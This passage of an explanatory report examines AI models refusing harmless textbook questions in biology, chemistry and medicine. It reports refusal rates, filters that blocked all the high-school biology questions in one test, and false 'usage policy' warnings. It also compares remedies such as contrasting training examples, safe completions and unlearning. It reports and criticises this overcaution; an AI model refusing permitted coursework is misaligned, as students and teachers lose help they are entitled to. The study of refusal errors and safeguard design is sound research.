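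The German survey also suggests that refusals would be most inconvenient before exams. Students used ChatGPT significantly more while preparing for exams than during the rest of the semester, and preclinical students used it more than clinical ones. Fable 5's refusals on the US licensing exam were concentrated in preclinical science. The students were using a different company's model, so the overlap shows only that preclinical students would lose most if their chatbot had a filter like Fable 5's.

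If a fallback model answers instead, students and teachers usually lose little. Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, correctly answered at least 83% of the MedQA licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. That makes a serious loss from the fallback look unlikely for coursework, although the questions were multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 would have explained its answers.

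Rewording a refused question also takes time. Anthropic's help page for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that users edit the message or explain why they are asking. When automatic switching is off, Fable 5 users can edit the question and retry, or send it to a weaker model. It is hard to say how long people spend on this. Rewording often fails, as it did for 91% of the rare-disease cases that Fable 5 had refused.

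Some refusals also cost a little money. On Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter blocks before Claude responds. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for such blocks in most other categories, and it says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. The charge for one question is trivial, but a company that runs a study app on Claude without a fallback pays for blocked questions even though its students get no answer.

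### Unpredictable refusals in class

A refusal rate that hardly bothers one student can be a problem for a teacher who uses a chatbot in front of a class. *From Tradition to Future in Veterinary Public Health Education* describes a conventional lesson followed by a session in which the researchers projected ChatGPT and typed in questions about harmful microbes in ready-to-eat food, such as what *Listeria* and *Salmonella* look like and why they endanger public health. The students watched the answers appear, and the researcher added no commentary. If the model refuses a question in a session like this, the students get no answer.

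Suppose a lesson includes ten questions and the model refuses each one with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of getting through the lesson without a refusal is:

(1 − r)¹⁰

If a model refuses 1% of harmless questions, and each refusal is independent of the others, a student who asks ten has about a 90% chance of getting them all answered. At a refusal rate of 20%, which is close to Claude Opus 4.7's rate on BioTIER's harmless questions, the chance is about 11%.

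Teachers can improve these odds by trying the questions beforehand, as the veterinary researchers did with sample prompts. This works only if the model behaves the same way later. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick (2026) complain that Claude's filters are erratic even when the model's version hasn't changed. In one week, Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about what a *k*-mer is (a stretch of genetic sequence of fixed length), yet it freely discussed the genomes of viruses that cause disease. They are working researchers describing their experience, not reporting a controlled test, but both refused questions would suit a first-year course. They add that the situation has since improved, although they think Opus 5.5 is a step backwards.

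*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* concluded in June that tutoring and coursework help in biology, chemistry and medicine were "largely unusable" on Fable 5. That was fair at the time, since the filter had just blocked all 15 high-school biology questions. The conclusion has been out of date since the August update, and even in June it didn't apply to people whose questions fell back to Opus 4.8.

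Teachers may also meet refusals when they prepare lessons. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports complaints that cybersecurity teaching materials and work on the structure of biological molecules were flagged as high-risk. We can't tell from complaints how often this happened.

### A message that the subject is forbidden

The wording of a refusal can mislead a student about the subject. When Fable 5's filter blocked the June test's question about natural selection in giraffes, Claude Code displayed an error message that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". The question did not violate the policy, but a student who believed the message would think that a standard part of the syllabus was against the rules.

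Other refusal messages are better because they don't accuse the user of anything. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk* (pell), a user describes asking Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The chat paused and the user got no answer from Opus 4.7, but the notice explained that the filters "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and offered an older model.

The difference could matter because many students already worry about false accusations. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, one of the most common reasons students gave for using AI less was fear that their university would accuse them of cheating. Some might plausibly react to a policy warning by dropping the question, or the topic, without asking a teacher. This is a guess, which a survey of students who had seen such a warning could test.

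A false warning also works against education that international treaties encourage. The OPCW has guidelines for chemistry teachers, and the 1986 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention noted the importance of including information about the ban on biological weapons in textbooks and in medical, scientific and military education.

Students can't learn why biological weapons are banned without discussing them, yet some models refuse questions on this topic more than any other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused nine of BioTIER's 12 harmless questions on the history and policy of biological weapons, so a student writing an essay on the treaty that bans them would have had good reason to choose another model.

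Some students need more than the history. *Chemistry for the Warfighter* describes undergraduates at the US Naval Academy who work with their professors on destroying chemical warfare agents, research that helps in designing protective equipment. Parts of this research may be sensitive enough to justify a filter, but the students also need to learn basic toxicology, and a filter that blocks both makes the protective work harder.

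*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, a 2026 editorial, argues for this teaching on security grounds. It says that a researcher who can't recognise when work has dangerous uses may become a liability, because automated laboratories and AI tools now let one person do more damage by accident or poor judgement. The editorial supports teaching the subject openly, with or without chatbots, but it doesn't endorse them and raises concerns about students who rely on a model instead of understanding the material themselves.

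### Switching to another model

A small comparison by Constantinides and Quick shows how easy it can be to get an answer elsewhere. In September 2026 they asked several models about a method that clinical laboratories use to remove human DNA from a patient's sample, so that the DNA of any microbes is easier to read. The question was mainly about how saponin, a soap-like substance from plants, acts on the membranes of human cells.

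Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered it, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro). Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded the answers. Opus 5 got 75%, and the open-weight models got between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and its effort setting. Their answers took 3 to 27 minutes, and the whole comparison cost $4.59.

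This is one question with one expert grader, so it is weak evidence about which model is best. It does show that everything the refusal withheld was available within minutes from Anthropic's own Opus 5.

A scientist was designing a vaccine against Lassa fever after a call from the Nigerian government. The scientist said that ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help, while DeepSeek gave much more. The scientist continued with DeepSeek and is now preparing to test the designs in the laboratory.

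These were researchers, and their requests were more advanced than coursework. Vaccine design is dual-use work that developers restrict on purpose, so ChatGPT and Claude may have correctly followed their developers' policies. The saponin question is closer to teaching because it is about how something works, not how to make anything dangerous. A student who asked a similar question in one of Anthropic's own apps would normally have got an answer from Opus 5 through the fallback. Constantinides and Quick used other software and got only the refusal.

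Switching models is also riskier for a student than for an expert. Quick could tell a 60% answer from an 85% one. He found the facts reliable in all the answers, but some models repeated doubtful claims from the literature without caveats, and a student would probably have missed that.

The closest evidence on whether students switch models after a refusal is about schools that block AI tools altogether. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had met a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those used a personal device instead, or about a quarter of all teenagers who use AI for schoolwork. Opening a second chatbot is easier than getting around a school's block, so we might expect even more students to switch after a single refusal, but the survey didn't cover that.

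Students' choice of AI tools varies by place. In the German survey, three-quarters of the medical students used no AI tool for studying other than ChatGPT. *The current status, knowledge, attitudes, and challenges of generative artificial intelligence use* surveyed nursing students at one centre in western China and found that 70% used two or three tools. DeepSeek (72%) and Doubao (70%) were the most popular, while only 7% used ChatGPT. Since an earlier DeepSeek model refused very little in BioTIER, many of these students probably already use a model that rarely refuses, without having switched to it because of refusals.

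When a model refuses a textbook question, a student who gets the answer elsewhere comes to no direct harm, because the answer is safe. But a student who has learned that the model refuses biology questions may take all of them elsewhere, including the rare one that a model should refuse.

### Who can't get an exemption

Professional life scientists can apply to Anthropic for looser biology safeguards. Undergraduates and school biology teachers would probably struggle to qualify, so they would be left with the strictest filter even though their questions are far less dangerous than a virologist's.

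The students affected by refusals include many who will never work in a laboratory. *Prioritising Microbiology in Secondary Education Addresses Emerging Scientific‐Social‐Educational Challenges and Competency Needs* argues that microbiology is useful in careers as varied as farming, law enforcement and journalism. A history student writing about the Soviet weapons programme has no professional reason to seek verification as a life scientist.

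Students also don't always choose their model. In the UK, 38% of undergraduates said their institution provides AI tools, most often ChatGPT, according to Advance HE. When a university or school picks a model, it also picks the filter for its students and teachers. A student can usually open a free alternative, but a teacher who has to use approved software may not be able to switch during a lesson.

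### The case that the cost is small

A student who asks 20 questions a week and loses five minutes to each refusal would lose about one minute a week if the model refuses 1% of them, and 20 minutes if it refuses 20%. Most students use models nearer the lower rate. A student whose question about ricin is refused can still find the explanation in the textbook or with a search engine. When American teenagers get stuck on schoolwork, 65% first try to solve the problem themselves or ask another person, and only 10% go first to an AI app.

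Students may also learn little from chatbots. Common Sense Media cites a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which general-purpose AI harmed high-school students' learning. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm but did not improve learning. The American Medical Association's *Using AI to study* warns that simply giving medical students access to ChatGPT or Claude often doesn't help. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those with AI support but no teacher feedback scored lowest and were the most confident, while those with both did best.

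These findings are a good reason to doubt that refusals harm learning much overall, but a weaker reason to accept refusals. The studies compare ways of using AI, but a filter blocks a question about giraffes because it is about biology, not because students would learn more by working through it alone.

Because the same information is available in textbooks, a wrongful refusal does only minor harm. But for the same reason, the refusal protects almost nobody, so there is little benefit to justify even that harm.

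Researchers could measure how much learning is lost to refusals by randomly assigning students on the same toxicology course to two versions of a study app, identical except for a filter in one that sometimes blocks harmless questions. They could compare exam results, the time students spent looking for answers, and how many students stopped asking about the blocked topics. Refusal rates, surveys of AI use and personal complaints don't measure lost learning.

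## Ways to answer textbook questions and still refuse dangerous ones

Developers who want a model to explain ricin but refuse to help make it can add harmless examples to refusal training, train the model to judge its own answer instead of the question, remove dangerous knowledge from the model, or loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Researchers have tested several of these methods, but mostly on prompts written to sound alarming, so the results may not apply directly to a student's question about anthrax.

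### Training on pairs that share a name

Contrasting examples are training requests that share a surface cue, such as an agent's name, but need different replies. For example, the model should explain why ricin stops protein synthesis but refuse to help someone make ricin.

The earlier ricin example shows why this should work. In that example, 990 of the 1,000 training requests that named ricin were harmful. Suppose a model reacts only to the name. It then has to give refusal the same probability every time, and its best choice is the share of ricin requests that are harmful, h. Its average loss is:

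average loss = −h × ln(h) − (1 − h) × ln(1 − h)

This is the most the model could still gain by learning to tell the two kinds of request apart. The table shows how this maximum grows as the developer adds harmless questions about ricin.

| Harmful ricin requests | Harmless ricin requests | Share harmful (h) | Average loss if the model uses only the name |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 990 | 10 | 99% | 0.056 |
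| 990 | 110 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 990 | 990 | 50% | 0.693 |

Adding 100 harmless questions makes the loss almost six times as large, so training pushes the model harder to use more than the name. When harmless and dangerous questions are equally common, the name doesn't help predict the right reply, and the model can do better than chance only by using the rest of the request.

The two examples in each pair also have to be alike in other ways. If all the harmless examples are short and all the harmful ones are long, the model can learn to react to length instead of harmfulness.

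*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to write about 16,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in 44 categories. One model picked out the people, places, objects and ideas in known harmful prompts and recorded how they were related. A second model used this material to write a new prompt, then revised it after a third judged whether it was harmless. The system kept a prompt only if at least one of several test models refused it and a final check found it harmless. Human annotators also checked the 1,100 prompts set aside for testing.

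Each training reply distinguishes a safe reading of the prompt from an unsafe one, answers the safe reading in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and ends with advice about caution.

The researchers then fine-tuned five small base models on about 12,000 ordinary examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The table shows the share of prompts that two of these models handled acceptably.

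| Test | Llama 3 8B, without | Llama 3 8B, with | Qwen 2.5 7B, without | Qwen 2.5 7B, with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless prompts from FalseReject | 57% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| Hard harmless prompts from *OR-Bench* | 45% | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| Harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench | 95% | 96% | 92% | 95% |

The models improved much more on FalseReject's own test, whose prompts came from the same process as the training examples, than on *OR-Bench*. A plainly worded textbook question about anthrax toxin is different from the prompts in both tests, so we can't tell from either figure how much the training would help with coursework.

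The scoring is also generous. A cautious partial answer counts as acceptable whether the prompt is harmless or harmful, so a model that gave such an answer to everything would score 100% on all three tests. If a student asked how sarin works, a reply with half the mechanism and a warning would count as a success. The training replies encourage a similar style. Still, Llama's rate of outright refusal on the FalseReject prompts dropped from about 43% to about 1%.

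FalseReject also helped models that were not careful enough with harmful prompts. After training on general reasoning examples alone, Llama handled 97% of the FalseReject prompts acceptably but only 17% of the harmful prompts in another test, AdvBench. Adding FalseReject examples raised both scores to 100%. Contrasting examples can therefore also teach a model to be more careful, although partial answers may account for some of this result too.

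Newer work suggests that the harmless examples have to closely resemble the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues, whose 248 matched examples did more than about 22,000 general ones, also tried looser matches. With the closest matches, the trained model refused 21% of a set of ordinary chatbot questions, compared with 60% with the loosest. But it also complied with more harmful requests, 8% compared with 4%.

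Compliance with harmful prompts rose more when the researchers used reinforcement learning. With matched examples instead of general ones, refusals on one set of harmless prompts fell from 67% to 18%, but compliance with the harmful prompts in Sorry-Bench rose from 8% to 25%. Those prompts cover 45 topics, many far less serious than weapons. A developer couldn't accept a similar increase for requests about nerve agents, and would have to check these separately before releasing the model.

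These results also suggest that pairs about ricin would help less with questions about sarin. A developer would need pairs for each group of agents that courses cover, and ideally for related subjects, because a model can react to a topic even when the question names nothing dangerous. Creating these pairs seems quite feasible, since introductory courses cover a limited number of agents and textbooks already contain the harmless half of each pair.

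### Judging the answer instead of the question

Training on contrasting examples still teaches a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded the model according to what its answer contained, a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training makes models too dependent on how a request is worded, and show that the earlier model o3 could respond in opposite ways to two requests for the same information.

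The training has two stages. In the fine-tuning stage, OpenAI gives a reasoning model each request together with the company's written policy on the subject and an instruction to consult it. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and trains the new model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The new model learns to think through the policy before it answers, without being shown the text. It also learns to choose between a full answer, a safe completion (general guidance without practical detail) and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

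In the reinforcement learning stage, other models score each reply for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The scores below are invented.

| Request | Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Why ricin stops protein synthesis | Full explanation | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Why ricin stops protein synthesis | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
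| Help making ricin | Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Help making ricin | Refusal with a reason and a safe alternative | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

A model trained this way loses a lot of reward if it refuses the textbook question and gains none if it gives dangerous instructions. This matches the argument about uplift, because the reward depends on what the reader could do with the answer, not on which pathogen, toxin or chemical is named.

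That is only true if the safety scores are accurate. Suppose the scoring model gives the full explanation a safety score of 0.5 just because it contains the word "ricin", which lowers its reward to 0.45. A vague paragraph with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety score of 1 would then earn more, so the model would learn to give vague answers, which are harder to notice than refusals.

OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether a request resembled one for advice on wrongdoing to whether a reply would make harm materially easier. If a user says they want to hurt people, the model should still decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else.

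To isolate the effect of this training, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. On 620 biology prompts, the versions were about equally safe, but the one trained with safe completions scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Among the biology replies that broke the policy, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's could have caused moderate or high harm.

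Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

This is good evidence about dangerous and borderline requests but weaker evidence about textbook questions. Some of the biology prompts were harmless and only sounded dangerous, but the main results combine them with the rest. The helpfulness scale also rewards better refusals, since a bare refusal scores 1, a reply with safety advice scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3. In the controlled comparison across all subjects, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless ones, so much of the improvement came from more useful refusals.

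BioTIER's questions are closer to what a student would ask, and the refusal-trained o3 already answered nearly all of the harmless ones, only slightly fewer than GPT-5.

### Whether a partial answer is good enough

GPT-5 does less well in an independent test of partial answers. For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 2,306 harmful health prompts into harmless ones, and kept the 31,920 rewrites that most of seven filtering models judged harmless. They gave these to 30 models and collected 1,000 hard prompts that at least ten models refused. The table shows refusals of the hard prompts on biological and chemical harm.

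| Model | Refused |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.5% |
| o4-mini | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0% |

On these figures, safe completions did not help, since GPT-5 refused slightly more than o4-mini, which OpenAI trained with ordinary refusals. But the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a safe completion often contains one. For example, a phrase search would count a sample GPT-5 reply in OpenAI's paper as a refusal because it opens by declining to give detailed instructions, even though it then offers several kinds of safe help.

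The benchmark's other measure supports this explanation. An AI judge decided whether each reply gave at least a partial answer, and GPT-5 scored highly on this despite its high refusal rate, so many of its "refusals" probably also contained useful information. Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave at least a partial answer to about 70% of the hard prompts and refused almost none, but it also rejected fewer of the openly harmful prompts than the GPT models did.

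There are other reasons not to apply the 83.5% to students. The researchers chose the hard prompts because models had refused them, and there are only about 120 of them. Some may not be harmless. One example in the paper seems to ask for help making medical images misleading, and 15 models refused it, perhaps correctly.

A partial answer is often the best reply to a borderline request. A toxicologist who wants detailed help with ricin can at least get the general principles and a pointer to the right regulations. But the full answer to a coursework question is already general, so a partial one leaves out what the student asked for. It is better to test whether the reply would earn full marks in an exam, because a benchmark that counts partial answers as successes will miss this failure, and one that searches for "I can't help" will count some good answers as refusals.

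Other developers' models now give partial answers too, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in RefusalBench. Researchers are also trying to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts refusals so that they explain the problem and offer a constructive alternative, without changing which questions the model refuses. That would be an improvement for someone with a dangerous request, but a student whose harmless question is wrongly refused would still not get an answer, even if the refusal were more polite.

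### Removing the knowledge

Another approach is to build a model that lacks dangerous knowledge. It could then answer questions that mention ricin much more freely, because even answering a dangerous one by mistake would reveal little. Researchers have tried removing the knowledge after training, which they call unlearning, and keeping it out of the training data.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did much of the early work on unlearning. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous information in biology, chemistry and computer security, without being the most sensitive information itself. They then developed a method that makes a model respond to dangerous topics more like a novice. They measured how the model's internal state differed when a prompt described it as a novice in a topic and when it described it as an expert, then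 trained the model to shift in the novice direction whenever it read text on that topic:

total loss = (distance from the novice-like state on dangerous text) + α × (distance from the original state on ordinary text)

The second term is there to protect everything else the model knows, and α sets how much weight it gets.

| Model | Biology questions in WMDP, before | After | General knowledge (MMLU), before | After |
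|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | 76.3% | 30.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so both models lost nearly all of the targeted knowledge. Their general scores fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 points, but those scores average 57 subjects, most of them unrelated to biology. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology, but its score on introductory virology dropped sharply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes too much.

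The likely cause resembles the problem with refusal training. The "ordinary text" came from Wikipedia articles on many subjects, so it did little to teach the model to keep harmless virology while losing the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but their method worked better without them, because text similar to the dangerous material tended to restore the knowledge they wanted to remove. They encourage others to find methods that can use such papers.

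In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. Their software searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". The stricter version discarded any document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. The other version ran such documents through a classifier for the last part of training and kept those classified as harmless.

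The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of the WMDP biology questions, and filtering had only minor effects on their general ability. A few hundred steps of extra training can restore knowledge that unlearning removes, but the filtered models still lacked most of the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps. This resistance to retraining matters mainly for models that anyone can download and modify.

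The effect on students is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology because it overlaps so much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. Their main measures therefore can't show what a filtered model knows about virology, where Li and colleagues found the damage. The stricter filter is also a keyword trigger, applied to the training data instead of the student's question. It would probably discard a textbook chapter on anthrax, because the chapter would contain two words from the list.

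A model without the knowledge may guess instead of refusing, and a student who gets a confident but wrong account of anthrax toxin is worse off than one who gets a refusal and opens a textbook. The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, so a student who pastes in a textbook page could get help understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could use the same ability to give trusted users a separate library of dual-use knowledge.

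Filtering might work well for students if it removed only specialist research papers. If Soice and colleagues are right that the most dangerous publications make up less than 1% of the literature, developers should be able to remove them and keep every textbook. The stricter filter discarded a much broader 8%, and O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

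### Verified access

Some people have good reasons to ask for advanced help that developers normally refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verified access, in which they loosen safeguards for users after checking their identity and professional purpose.

Checks on who is asking can justify answering a request that a filter should otherwise block. Suppose that missing a harmful request is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Under the threshold rule, the filter should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 1 million chance of being harmful. A dual-use request from an unknown user might have a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is over the threshold. If checks on a laboratory reduce that chance to 1 in 10 million, the same request is well under it.

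Anthropic has exempted some users from its classifiers on a small scale since at least 2025. It reported that staff first checked whether the user's organisation was legitimate, whether the user followed Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. Anthropic says the current version, its Life Sciences Verification Program, gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic also said it had worked with the US government to develop an access programme for biology.

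OpenAI has several programmes, all mainly for organisations:

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations that pass OpenAI's checks | OpenAI's main models for biology work |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| GPT-Rosalind trusted access | Eligible organisations worldwide | A specialised model for biology and drug research |
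| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects, and lists biosafety and security controls among the things OpenAI considers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to describe their organisation and what they plan to do. The specialised model GPT‑Rosalind became available worldwide in September, after a preview that began in April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserves access for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research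 and have strong security. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* covers projects such as monitoring disease and developing medical countermeasures.

None of these descriptions mentions students or schoolteachers. A doctoral student in an approved laboratory could probably use its access, and a university might qualify for access for its research staff. But a school has no biosafety programme to show OpenAI, and a school student isn't a life science professional.

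Extending verification to students would be the wrong solution anyway. Verification lowers p, but a textbook answer gives almost no uplift, whoever is asking, so students shouldn't have to prove who they are to learn what they could find in any library.

Verified access for researchers could affect students indirectly. A company that offers it can keep a strict filter on dual-use work without losing its professional users, which leaves it freer to concentrate on letting basic questions through. But if most of the complaints came from those professionals, the company might also be under less pressure to fix the remaining refusals, since students don't usually have a contact at the company to complain to.

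### Matching the remedy to the refusal

The remedies address different triggers, and their evidence varies a lot in quality.

| Remedy | Trigger it addresses | Evidence of fewer wrongful refusals | Evidence on dangerous requests | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting examples | Names, and topics if the pairs cover them | Strong in small models, but not tested on coursework | Mixed: no loss with FalseReject, more compliance in Xue and colleagues' tests | Anyone whose question resembles the harmless examples |
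| Safe completions | Names and topics, if the scoring depends on content | More helpful replies, with little evidence on textbook questions | Good: similar or better safety, and milder failures | Mostly people with borderline requests |
| Unlearning | None directly | None, and it damaged introductory virology | Near-chance scores on WMDP biology, but extra training can reverse it | Mainly developers who want a further safeguard |
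| Filtering training data | None directly | None, and the effect on virology is unclear | Strong for memorised facts, weak when a user supplies the text | Mainly developers of open-weight models |
| Verified access | Topics and tasks | Looser safeguards by design | Depends on how good the checks are | Professionals at approved organisations |

For students, contrasting examples are the most promising way to fix refusals that come from the model itself. They directly correct the imbalance that makes a name such a good shortcut for deciding what to refuse, and a developer can write them cheaply from a course syllabus. Safe completions complement them well by limiting the damage when the model misjudges a dangerous request.

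Neither approach helps if a separate filter blocks the question first, as happened with most of the refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal. The developer then has to improve the filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on BioTIER suggest that a stricter filter need not block many more harmless questions. A developer should therefore find out which part of the system is refusing before choosing a remedy.

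These remedies have been tested least on questions about nerve agents. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions but did not try to make a model unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. Yuan and colleagues' case study covers biology, and *Health-ORSC-Bench* puts biology and chemistry in one category. A developer could use any of the remedies on questions about sarin, but would have to run its own tests to see whether a pharmacology student then gets a full answer.
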